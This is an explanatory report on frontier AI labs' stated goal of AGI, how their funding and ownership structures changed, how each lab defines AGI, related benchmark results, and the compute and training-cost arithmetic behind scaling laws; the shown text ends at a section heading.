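# AGI as the Stated Goal of Frontier AI Labs, and the Capital It Takes to Pursue It

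## The labs, their goal and the sums involved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or surpasses people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems say they are working toward it. Some now also aim for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Each company words its goal differently, and they have no common test for either AGI or superintelligence. They also say that reaching these goals takes computing power on a scale that only very large investors, cloud companies or stock markets can pay for.

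A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the state of the art. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures the industry, lists five in its set of estimates, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Chinese labs also train strong models, but China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

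| Lab (best-known product) | Started | Stated mission, in brief | Owner or legal form, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 2015 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2021 | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit | Public benefit corporation with shares on the Nasdaq exchange |
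| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | 2010 | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI (Grok) | 2023 | Create a "truth seeking" AI | Part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's publicly traded rocket company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Part of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram |

Only OpenAI names AGI in the sentence that states its mission. Google DeepMind describes AGI as what AI will "ultimately" become. The lab combines two older teams, Google Brain and DeepMind, and DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general AI systems. Whether Meta shares the goal is doubtful. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in a June 2025 memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that superintelligence was "coming into sight". Two months later, Fortune (2025) argued that Meta's real mission was still to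 improve the products that keep people on its social networks.

The lab in the xAI row has changed names. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and the lab became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October, Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

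### Compute, and why labs buy it years ahead

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. It comes from specialized chips, housed by the tens of thousands in data centers, and is measured in arithmetic operations, chips, electrical power or money. Training is the long computation that produces a model, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of numbers until its predictions fit the training data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. A lab pays for training before it has a model to sell, while its spending on inference grows with the number of customers.

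Labs also use a great deal of compute on experiments and on models they never release. Together with the final training runs, this makes up research and development (R&D) compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. In 2024 the R&D share was higher, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs.

OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years in terms of electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which is enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. To compare the labs, Epoch AI converts their capacity into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0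 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for xAI. The margins are wide (Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million), so outsiders can't be sure which lab was ahead.

The labs' finances depend partly on who owns the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, cloud companies that build data centers and sell time on the machines. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips, but they have to share them with the rest of the business. SpaceX built its own data centers quickly and now rents out part of them, including to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

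At this scale, renting computing capacity mostly means committing to it years in advance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand keeps exceeding supply. A data center also needs a site and a power contract before any chips are installed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 was heading for nearly $700 billion, with some of that going to leases and power contracts for future capacity. A company building on this scale for one very large customer has good reason to want that customer's commitment before it starts. A lab that waits until it has the revenue may find that its rivals have taken the capacity.

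Anthropic disclosed its computing commitments in October 2026, when it filed its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future purchases of cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much its models are used, but many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with limited or no notice. The lab therefore bears the risk that demand falls short, and it needs either a great deal of cash or investors who will supply it.

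### Owning a company and controlling it

A lab's legal form affects what investors can get in return. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its donors acquire no claim on what it later earns. Its board has to use its funds for the purpose in its charter. An ordinary company sells shares, which normally give their holders a claim on the company's profits and value, and a vote in choosing the directors, who oversee the company in the shareholders' financial interest.

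A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that can sell shares like any other, but its directors have a wider duty. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes that duty under the law of Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. The description doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Two PBCs with the same mission could strike very different balances, so a lot depends on who picks the directors.

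Companies can also separate voting power from the claim on profits by issuing more than one class of shares, each with its own voting and economic rights. They usually do this so that founders can sell most of the company while keeping most of the votes. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Among all companies that went public that year, the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

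Control of a company can therefore be separate from ownership, as it is at both of the large independent labs. When OpenAI finished reorganizing in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Although Microsoft owned slightly more than the Foundation, OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and that it can replace them at any time. At Anthropic, the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Amazon and Google hold stock with a claim on profits but no votes, except where the law requires them.

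### Three sums

In December 2015 a group of donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, a new nonprofit. The donors included its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, as well as the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business (OpenAI, 2015). *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) described technology giants banding together "to invest" the money. OpenAI's word, "donating", is more accurate because the donors were to get no financial stake in return. OpenAI did not yet have the full sum in hand, and it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. That was realistic at the time, as OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, according to tax filings cited by AI Business (2019).

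The next $1 billion came from Microsoft, in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained in the announcement that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power". The sum was the same as in 2015, but this time it was an investment, on which Microsoft stood to make a return. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of the cash was likely to flow back to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. Microsoft was therefore a strategic investor, the finance term for one that also sells to the company it backs, buys from it or competes with it.

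On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The total of $81.3 billion was a record for a stock market debut. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million of the Anthropic shares, for about $2 billion. The company sold the other 956 million, raising about $79.4 billion before the banks' fees.

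Inflation accounts for very little of an eightyfold rise in eleven years. The comparison with the two earlier sums may even understate the change, because compute spending has grown faster than fundraising. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarter's rate, the new money would pay for about two years of compute, but the rate has been quadrupling annually. The new money would cover about a sixth of the $475 billion or more in cloud commitments.

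OpenAI may follow with its own listing. It announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an IPO but had not decided when to go public. Investors valued it at $852 billion at the time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026).

### The argument from capital

Funding moved from a gift to an investment by a business partner to a public sale of stock, and the labs' legal structures changed over the same years. The standard explanation is that building AGI takes a lot of compute, because the most capable systems have tended to be the ones that used the most, and a lab has to pay for compute before the resulting model can earn anything. People who supply that much capital want returns and rights, which a lab set up as a nonprofit can't offer. So the lab changes its structure, which changes who owns it and perhaps who controls it.

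OpenAI has said more than once that its mission requires large amounts of capital. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, people and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in control. Fortune (2019) reported that in October of that year Altman, by then chief executive, said OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". By December 2024 the caps had become an obstacle to raising money, and Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI as writing that investors, "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity and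 less structural bespokeness". The reorganization of October 2025 gave investors ordinary stock.

These statements are good evidence of how OpenAI justified the changes but weaker evidence of what caused them, since a company that wants a new structure has an incentive to call it necessary. OpenAI's reasons in 2019 also included attracting employees with startup-like equity, which a lab might want to do even if compute were cheap.

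Scale also does not automatically require outside capital, because customers can pay for compute too. According to Kahn, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before its listing. On those numbers, the company was raising money almost entirely for spending it had committed to but not yet made. It still needed capital, but how much depended on how much compute it chose to commit to.

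Meta's lab can get its compute without courting outside investors because its parent company is rich. Advertising, which supplies nearly all of Meta's revenue, brought in $46.6 billion in a single quarter of 2025. If labs change their structures because they need capital, independent labs should have done so when they needed money and in the ways investors asked for, and labs with rich parent companies should show no such pattern.

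Anthropic's listing most challenges the claim that investors get rights in return for their money. Buyers paid a record sum for shares that together can never carry more than 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. The buyers got a claim on future profits but very little say in how the company is run. At least in late 2026, a lab in high demand could raise $81 billion without giving its investors control.

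## How each lab defines AGI

Some of the labs raising this capital have defined AGI, while others have only named it as their goal. The term is older than any of the labs. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do nearly any job that needed human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He used it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this definition leaves open which tasks and which people.

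### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." The wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

An economic definition of AGI lets outsiders compare a system's output with work that people already get paid for, without settling whether the system really thinks. Morris and colleagues grant these advantages but see two drawbacks. Some abilities that are part of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear market value. And a system creates economic value only once somebody deploys it, which laws or social resistance can delay long after it is able to do the work. They would call a system AGI as soon as it has the ability, even if nobody has deployed it.

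The Charter's definition is also ambiguous. "Humans" could mean typical workers or the best in each field, and "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Physical labor is economically valuable too, so on a literal reading AGI needs robots. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant this, since it had shut its robotics research division in 2021. Altman has since taken more interest in robots, predicting in July 2026 that they would have their "ChatGPT moment" within two to three years, according to Long Yue (2026) in *Altman Reviews OpenAI's Hardest Year*, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

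OpenAI has also used looser definitions than the one in its Charter. On its website, *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or economic value. In 2024 the company adopted a five-tier scale of progress that ends with AI able to do the work of an organization. Fortune (2024) noted that the scale did not make clear where superintelligence fits. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used other standards, first a threshold of about $100 billion in profit and later the verdict of an expert panel.

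In April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set the goal of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. It mentions AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted the new text as a move away from AGI toward questions of power. That interpretation looks premature, because six weeks later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed three goals for the company in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. A personal AGI is a product that each customer can have, whereas the Charter describes a threshold in what machines can do. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that they do not want to automate everything. That is compatible with building AGI as the Charter defines it only if people choose not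 to use it for much of the work it could do.

### Google DeepMind

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed defining AGI with a grid instead of a single threshold. One axis is performance, how well a system does a task compared with people, and the other is generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General systems in September 2023 |
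|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
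| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be superintelligence |

A system must reach the required performance on most cognitive tasks to qualify for a level of AGI. These tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help, but not physical work. From level 2 up, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate people.

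Morris and colleagues placed Legg's definition at level 2 and OpenAI's at level 4. If they are right, Google DeepMind could reasonably call a system AGI two levels before OpenAI could. OpenAI's placement is debatable, though, because a system slightly above level 2 would meet its definition if "outperform humans" means doing better than the typical worker.

The grid provides terms for describing progress toward AGI but no test for measuring it. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or fix how many a system must pass, beyond saying that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the grid with treating generality explicitly but finds no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks. The lab that wrote the grid makes those decisions and has a commercial interest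 in the result. Another criticism is that the generality axis has only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five levels of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the highest being an agent that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to do the measuring. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This would produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses rather than a pass mark. Burnell and colleagues published only made-up profiles as illustrations, because they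 thought existing tests left too many gaps, especially in attention, learning and social cognition.

The human baseline changed between the two papers. The 2026 sample would represent adults with at least a high school education, whatever their skills. On a calculus task, the median person in that sample is much easier to beat than the median person who knows calculus.

### "Powerful AI" and superintelligence

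The purpose clause in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus refers to "advanced AI" rather than AGI. Willison (2026) found the same phrase in the company's 2021 founding document. The clause sets no capability threshold, so there is no definite point at which the company would have fulfilled its purpose.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI an imprecise term with too much science-fiction baggage. By powerful AI he meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can carry out assignments lasting days or weeks on its own. He imagined millions of copies running at once. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which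 AI develops better AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Its working target therefore resembles OpenAI's automated researcher, though the two companies describe their goals differently in official language.

Superintelligence has a higher threshold than AGI in most definitions. Morris and colleagues define it as a general system at level 5, able to do a wide range of tasks better than any person. They add that it might also do things people can't do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals.

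Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Taken literally, this is stricter than level 5 because it allows no exceptions. In Meta's slogan, "personal" describes who the system would serve, not what it could do.

Microsoft uses "superintelligence" for something more limited. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a program for "humanist superintelligence," meaning very capable systems with restricted autonomy that mostly work in particular fields such as medicine. On DeepMind's grid, many of these would be superhuman narrow systems, not AGI. Before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman had proposed a blunter test of AI, which was to give a system $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million.

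Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, defined AGI in 2024 as AI smarter than the smartest human. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, has publicly named AGI as its goal but leaves the term largely undefined.

### Where the definitions differ

| Definition | Which people are the yardstick | Which tasks count | Must it act on its own? | Match or surpass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "Humans", not specified | Most economically valuable work | Yes | Surpass |
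| Google DeepMind's Competent AGI | The median adult with the relevant skill | Most cognitive tasks | No | Match |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields, done by computer | Yes, for days or weeks | Surpass |
| Musk's AGI | The smartest person | Not specified | Not specified | Surpass |
| Meta's superintelligence | Everyone | All | Not specified | Surpass |
| Microsoft's humanist superintelligence | Not specified | Mostly chosen fields | Only within limits | Surpass |

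In the autonomy column, "autonomous" can mean that a system finishes long assignments without help or that it sets its own goals. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as a fully independent agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but their owners can still choose a lower one. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that this scale describes people's decisions about deployment and does not measure the system's capacity for self-direction. A system that could work for days on instructions but never began anything by itself would meet Amodei's description on this point. Whether it would be "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's sense depends on which kind of autonomy the Charter means.

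None of the definitions in the table mentions cost. A system that matches an accountant at a hundredth of the price could displace more accountants than a better but more expensive one. For investors, the difference between matching and surpassing people may therefore matter less than the labs' wording suggests.

### Scoring AGI by cognitive ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It proposes scoring AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

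OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 points out of 10 for reasoning about new problems. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several limits of their own framework. The equal weights are one choice among many, and the example questions are specific to English. The total can also be misleading, because a system could score 90% yet be unable to remember anything it learned the day before, so they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Graders who apply the framework by hand may reach different scores. Burnell and colleagues add that earlier efforts of this kind do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Morris and colleagues had already warned that a test designed for humans may not measure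 the same thing in a machine.

Researchers disagree about whether workarounds for an AI model's weak memory should count as memory. Developers give models very long documents to work from or let them search stored notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" that mask the missing ability, and argue that they break down on tasks with weeks of accumulated context. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. On their approach, a workaround counts as the ability if it works reliably. Testing systems on work that takes weeks could settle much of the disagreement.

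Hendrycks and colleagues exclude economic value from their definition of AGI, since a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter is closer to replacement AI than to what Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI.

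### What one test score implies

The same result can count for or against AGI, depending on the definition. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the brief, the input files and their own finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

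An AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks using software tools, receives the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the two pieces of work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 95 of the 230 projects in the index's private test set.

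That score falls short of the standard in OpenAI's Charter, because it is below half and includes projects where the agent only equaled the professional. The index also counts every project equally. Since the average project cost $633, more than three times the median, a few expensive projects make up much of the total value, and 41% of the projects could be worth far more or less than 41% of the money. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require talking to the client, which probably raises AI's score. They also left out back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser, and this probably lowers the score.

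DeepMind's grid gives a less definite answer. The freelancers who supplied the projects had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform, so matching one of them is a fair proxy for competence. But the grid concerns tasks, and a project is a series of tasks that can fail at any step. If a project has ten independent steps that must all go right, an agent that gets each step right 92% of the time would finish only about 43% of its projects. A system could therefore be competent at most individual tasks and still fail most projects, so the score neither shows that Claude Fable 5.2 is a Competent AGI nor rules it out.

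The index is largely irrelevant to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses one well-educated adult as its standard. Mazeika and colleagues note that the index compares AI with the combined specialties of the remote workforce. Very few adults could produce professional work in architecture, animation and data analysis, and most people would probably score far below 41.3%. Yet a system with that score could still lack an ability that nearly everyone has, such as remembering last week's work.

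The result is stronger evidence that powerful AI has not been reached, since a system that carries out long assignments on its own and surpasses Nobel winners in most fields should be able to complete a $200 design job. It also shows that superintelligence as Meta defines it has not been reached, because professionals still did better on nearly six in ten projects.

### OpenAI's "AGI era"

While outside researchers were working on tests, OpenAI's leaders said AGI was close. In July 2026, Altman called it "very close" and said the company's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, according to Long. In August, he told Time that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (Heath 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*).

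OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from a report in The New Stack. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) presented them as a firmer company statement that the model "marks the beginning" of the era. Brockman had encouraged that reading by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of the briefing.

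Until April 2026, a declaration of AGI could have affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. After that, OpenAI's executives could use the word without affecting those rights. They also had a commercial reason to use it, since the company had filed for a stock listing in June. The Charter's definition of AGI still applied, and the evidence that Astra met it was thin. In Anthropic's November comparison, the model completed about 21% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Anthropic is a competitor, but even twice that score would fall short of the "most" in the Charter's definition.

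At a conference held by the news organization Semafor, an interviewer asked Altman whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement. Altman answered that, as with AGI, it was hard to draw a clear line, and that one couldn't simply say that AGI had not existed before and now suddenly did. He added that OpenAI used its own AI to speed up work on new models but had "absolutely not" reached the point where AI designs its successors without human supervision. In November, a video clip of the exchange spread online with the false claim that he had announced the arrival of AGI. The clip left out the context, as the Chinese financial site JRJ explained in *Altman Announces AGI Has Been Achieved?* (2026).

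Altman's August forecast is hard to reconcile with his November answer. If no clear line exists, nobody can check whether OpenAI crossed it by the end of the year. At best, the forecast showed what label Altman would be willing to give a system.

### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Some researchers think the field would do better without the term "AGI". *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that the term makes people who want different things appear to agree, and that it lets developers put off hard choices about what a system is for, since a general system is supposed to do everything. The paper proposes replacing the single goal with several specific ones and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

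*AGI Is Not a Milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) argues that the arrival of AGI would not be an unmistakable event with immediate consequences, as the first nuclear explosion was. AI changes the economy only as businesses and institutions adopt it, which takes much longer than building it. A company's announcement that it has AGI would therefore give governments and businesses nothing in particular to act on. Results on the Remote Labor Index fit this view. Scores rose very fast, from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, but no point along the way stands out as the arrival of AGI.

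Siegler's more cynical explanation is that AGI has become a marketing term and Brockman used it as one. The events of 2026 give him some support, since OpenAI's executives used the word most freely after it had lost its contractual force.

AGI can be a useful goal even if it is loosely defined. Morris and colleagues note that human-level intelligence has guided AI research, openly or not, since the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. They also think a vague goal can become more precise, much as agreed levels of driving automation made it easier to discuss self-driving cars. Even a vague goal rules out some strategies. A lab that wants general ability has reason to build one large model and improve it across the board instead of making a separate program for each market, so it buys compute long before it knows which uses will be profitable. Investors can follow this reasoning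 without agreeing on what counts as AGI.

The goal's influence on a company's daily work is less certain. OpenAI had the same mission throughout 2025, yet it spread its effort across consumer apps and media projects, partly because it worried that revenue would not keep up with its computing purchases. Long reports that Altman later blamed himself for the lack of focus. In *Our principles*, Altman attributed "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in universal prosperity, a vaguer aim than AGI.

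Vague definitions of AGI do the most harm when someone has to act on its arrival. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Without an agreed test for success, a rival would struggle to show that the promise applied. Shareholders have less need for a test, because their claim on the company's profits doesn't depend on whether it calls its systems AGI.

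## Why the labs think AGI needs so much computing power

Nobody can work out from these definitions how much compute AGI would take. The labs believe it will take an enormous amount largely because of scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published an influential set for language models in 2020. One of them, Dario Amodei, co-founded Anthropic the following year.

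### The formula behind the belief

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To measure a scaling law, researchers train many fairly small models, varying the amount of text and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They record how badly each model predicts text it wasn't trained on, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to models that would be far too expensive to build as a test.

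The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. A, B, α and β are constants found by fitting the curve. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from training it on too little text. Together they are the reducible error.

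Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total compute C is:

C ≈ 6ND

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that each parameter contributes to a prediction. The other four calculate how to adjust the parameter afterward. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

With a fixed budget, doubling a model's size means halving its training data. A bigger model alone would reduce the error from limited model size but not the error from limited data, so a lab gets the best results by increasing both as its budget grows. With the best split, the reducible error falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is compute. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) gives the published exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the combined exponent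 about −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.154, or 0.70, a reduction of only about 30%. Halving the error takes about 90 times the compute.

That is a poor return, but it seemed dependable. A lab could forecast how much a bigger model would improve before paying for it, and in the formula, more compute always helps. Anyone who also believed that lower loss would eventually bring general ability had a reason to seek the largest budget possible. The formula doesn't support that belief, because it has no value of L at which a system becomes AGI.

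According to Hao and Merrill, Besiroglu and colleagues revised the exponents to 0.35 and 0.37 in a 2024 replication. With those exponents, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible error. Merrill and colleagues (2026) found lower exponents for three families of language models, for which ten times the compute removes only 21% to 23%.

A bigger change is that the formula now covers less of what makes a model good. It describes pre-training, the first long pass through a mass of text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from later stages, when developers refine the model for particular tasks or let it use more compute to answer a question, but that larger pre-training runs still help.

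Text is also running short. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text (range: 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion), and that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ operations calls for about 58 trillion tokens. A run 100 times larger calls for 580 trillion, nearly double Epoch AI's central estimate. Developers can reuse text or have other models write more, but when Epoch AI made its estimate, such synthetic data had brought reliable gains mostly in narrow areas like math and coding.

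### What a training run costs

To turn operations into money, one divides them by the useful speed of a chip and multiplies the resulting chip-hours by the price:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization) × price per chip-hour

A chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so it runs below its top speed. Utilization is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At about 20% utilization, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Labs often train with 16-bit numbers, which halve the top speed, so they would need 40% utilization to reach the same useful speed.

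In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that is roughly 350 million chip-hours. The run would cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour, and 100,000 chips would need nearly five months to finish it.

A larger run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to New York Times figures quoted by Parekh and based on Epoch AI's estimates. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in 2018. On the same assumptions as before, Astra's training would cost just under $1.4 billion. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses a similar figure of $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026. Labs rarely publish these numbers, so there may have been larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

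The cost of a training run depends as much on the price per chip-hour as on the number of operations, and $2 may be too low when chips are scarce. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic leases SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 200,000 AI chips, for about $1.25 billion a month. That is as much as $8.50 per chip-hour. At that price, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $3 billion. The comparison is rough, since some of those chips are probably faster than an H100.

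### Demand beyond the final run

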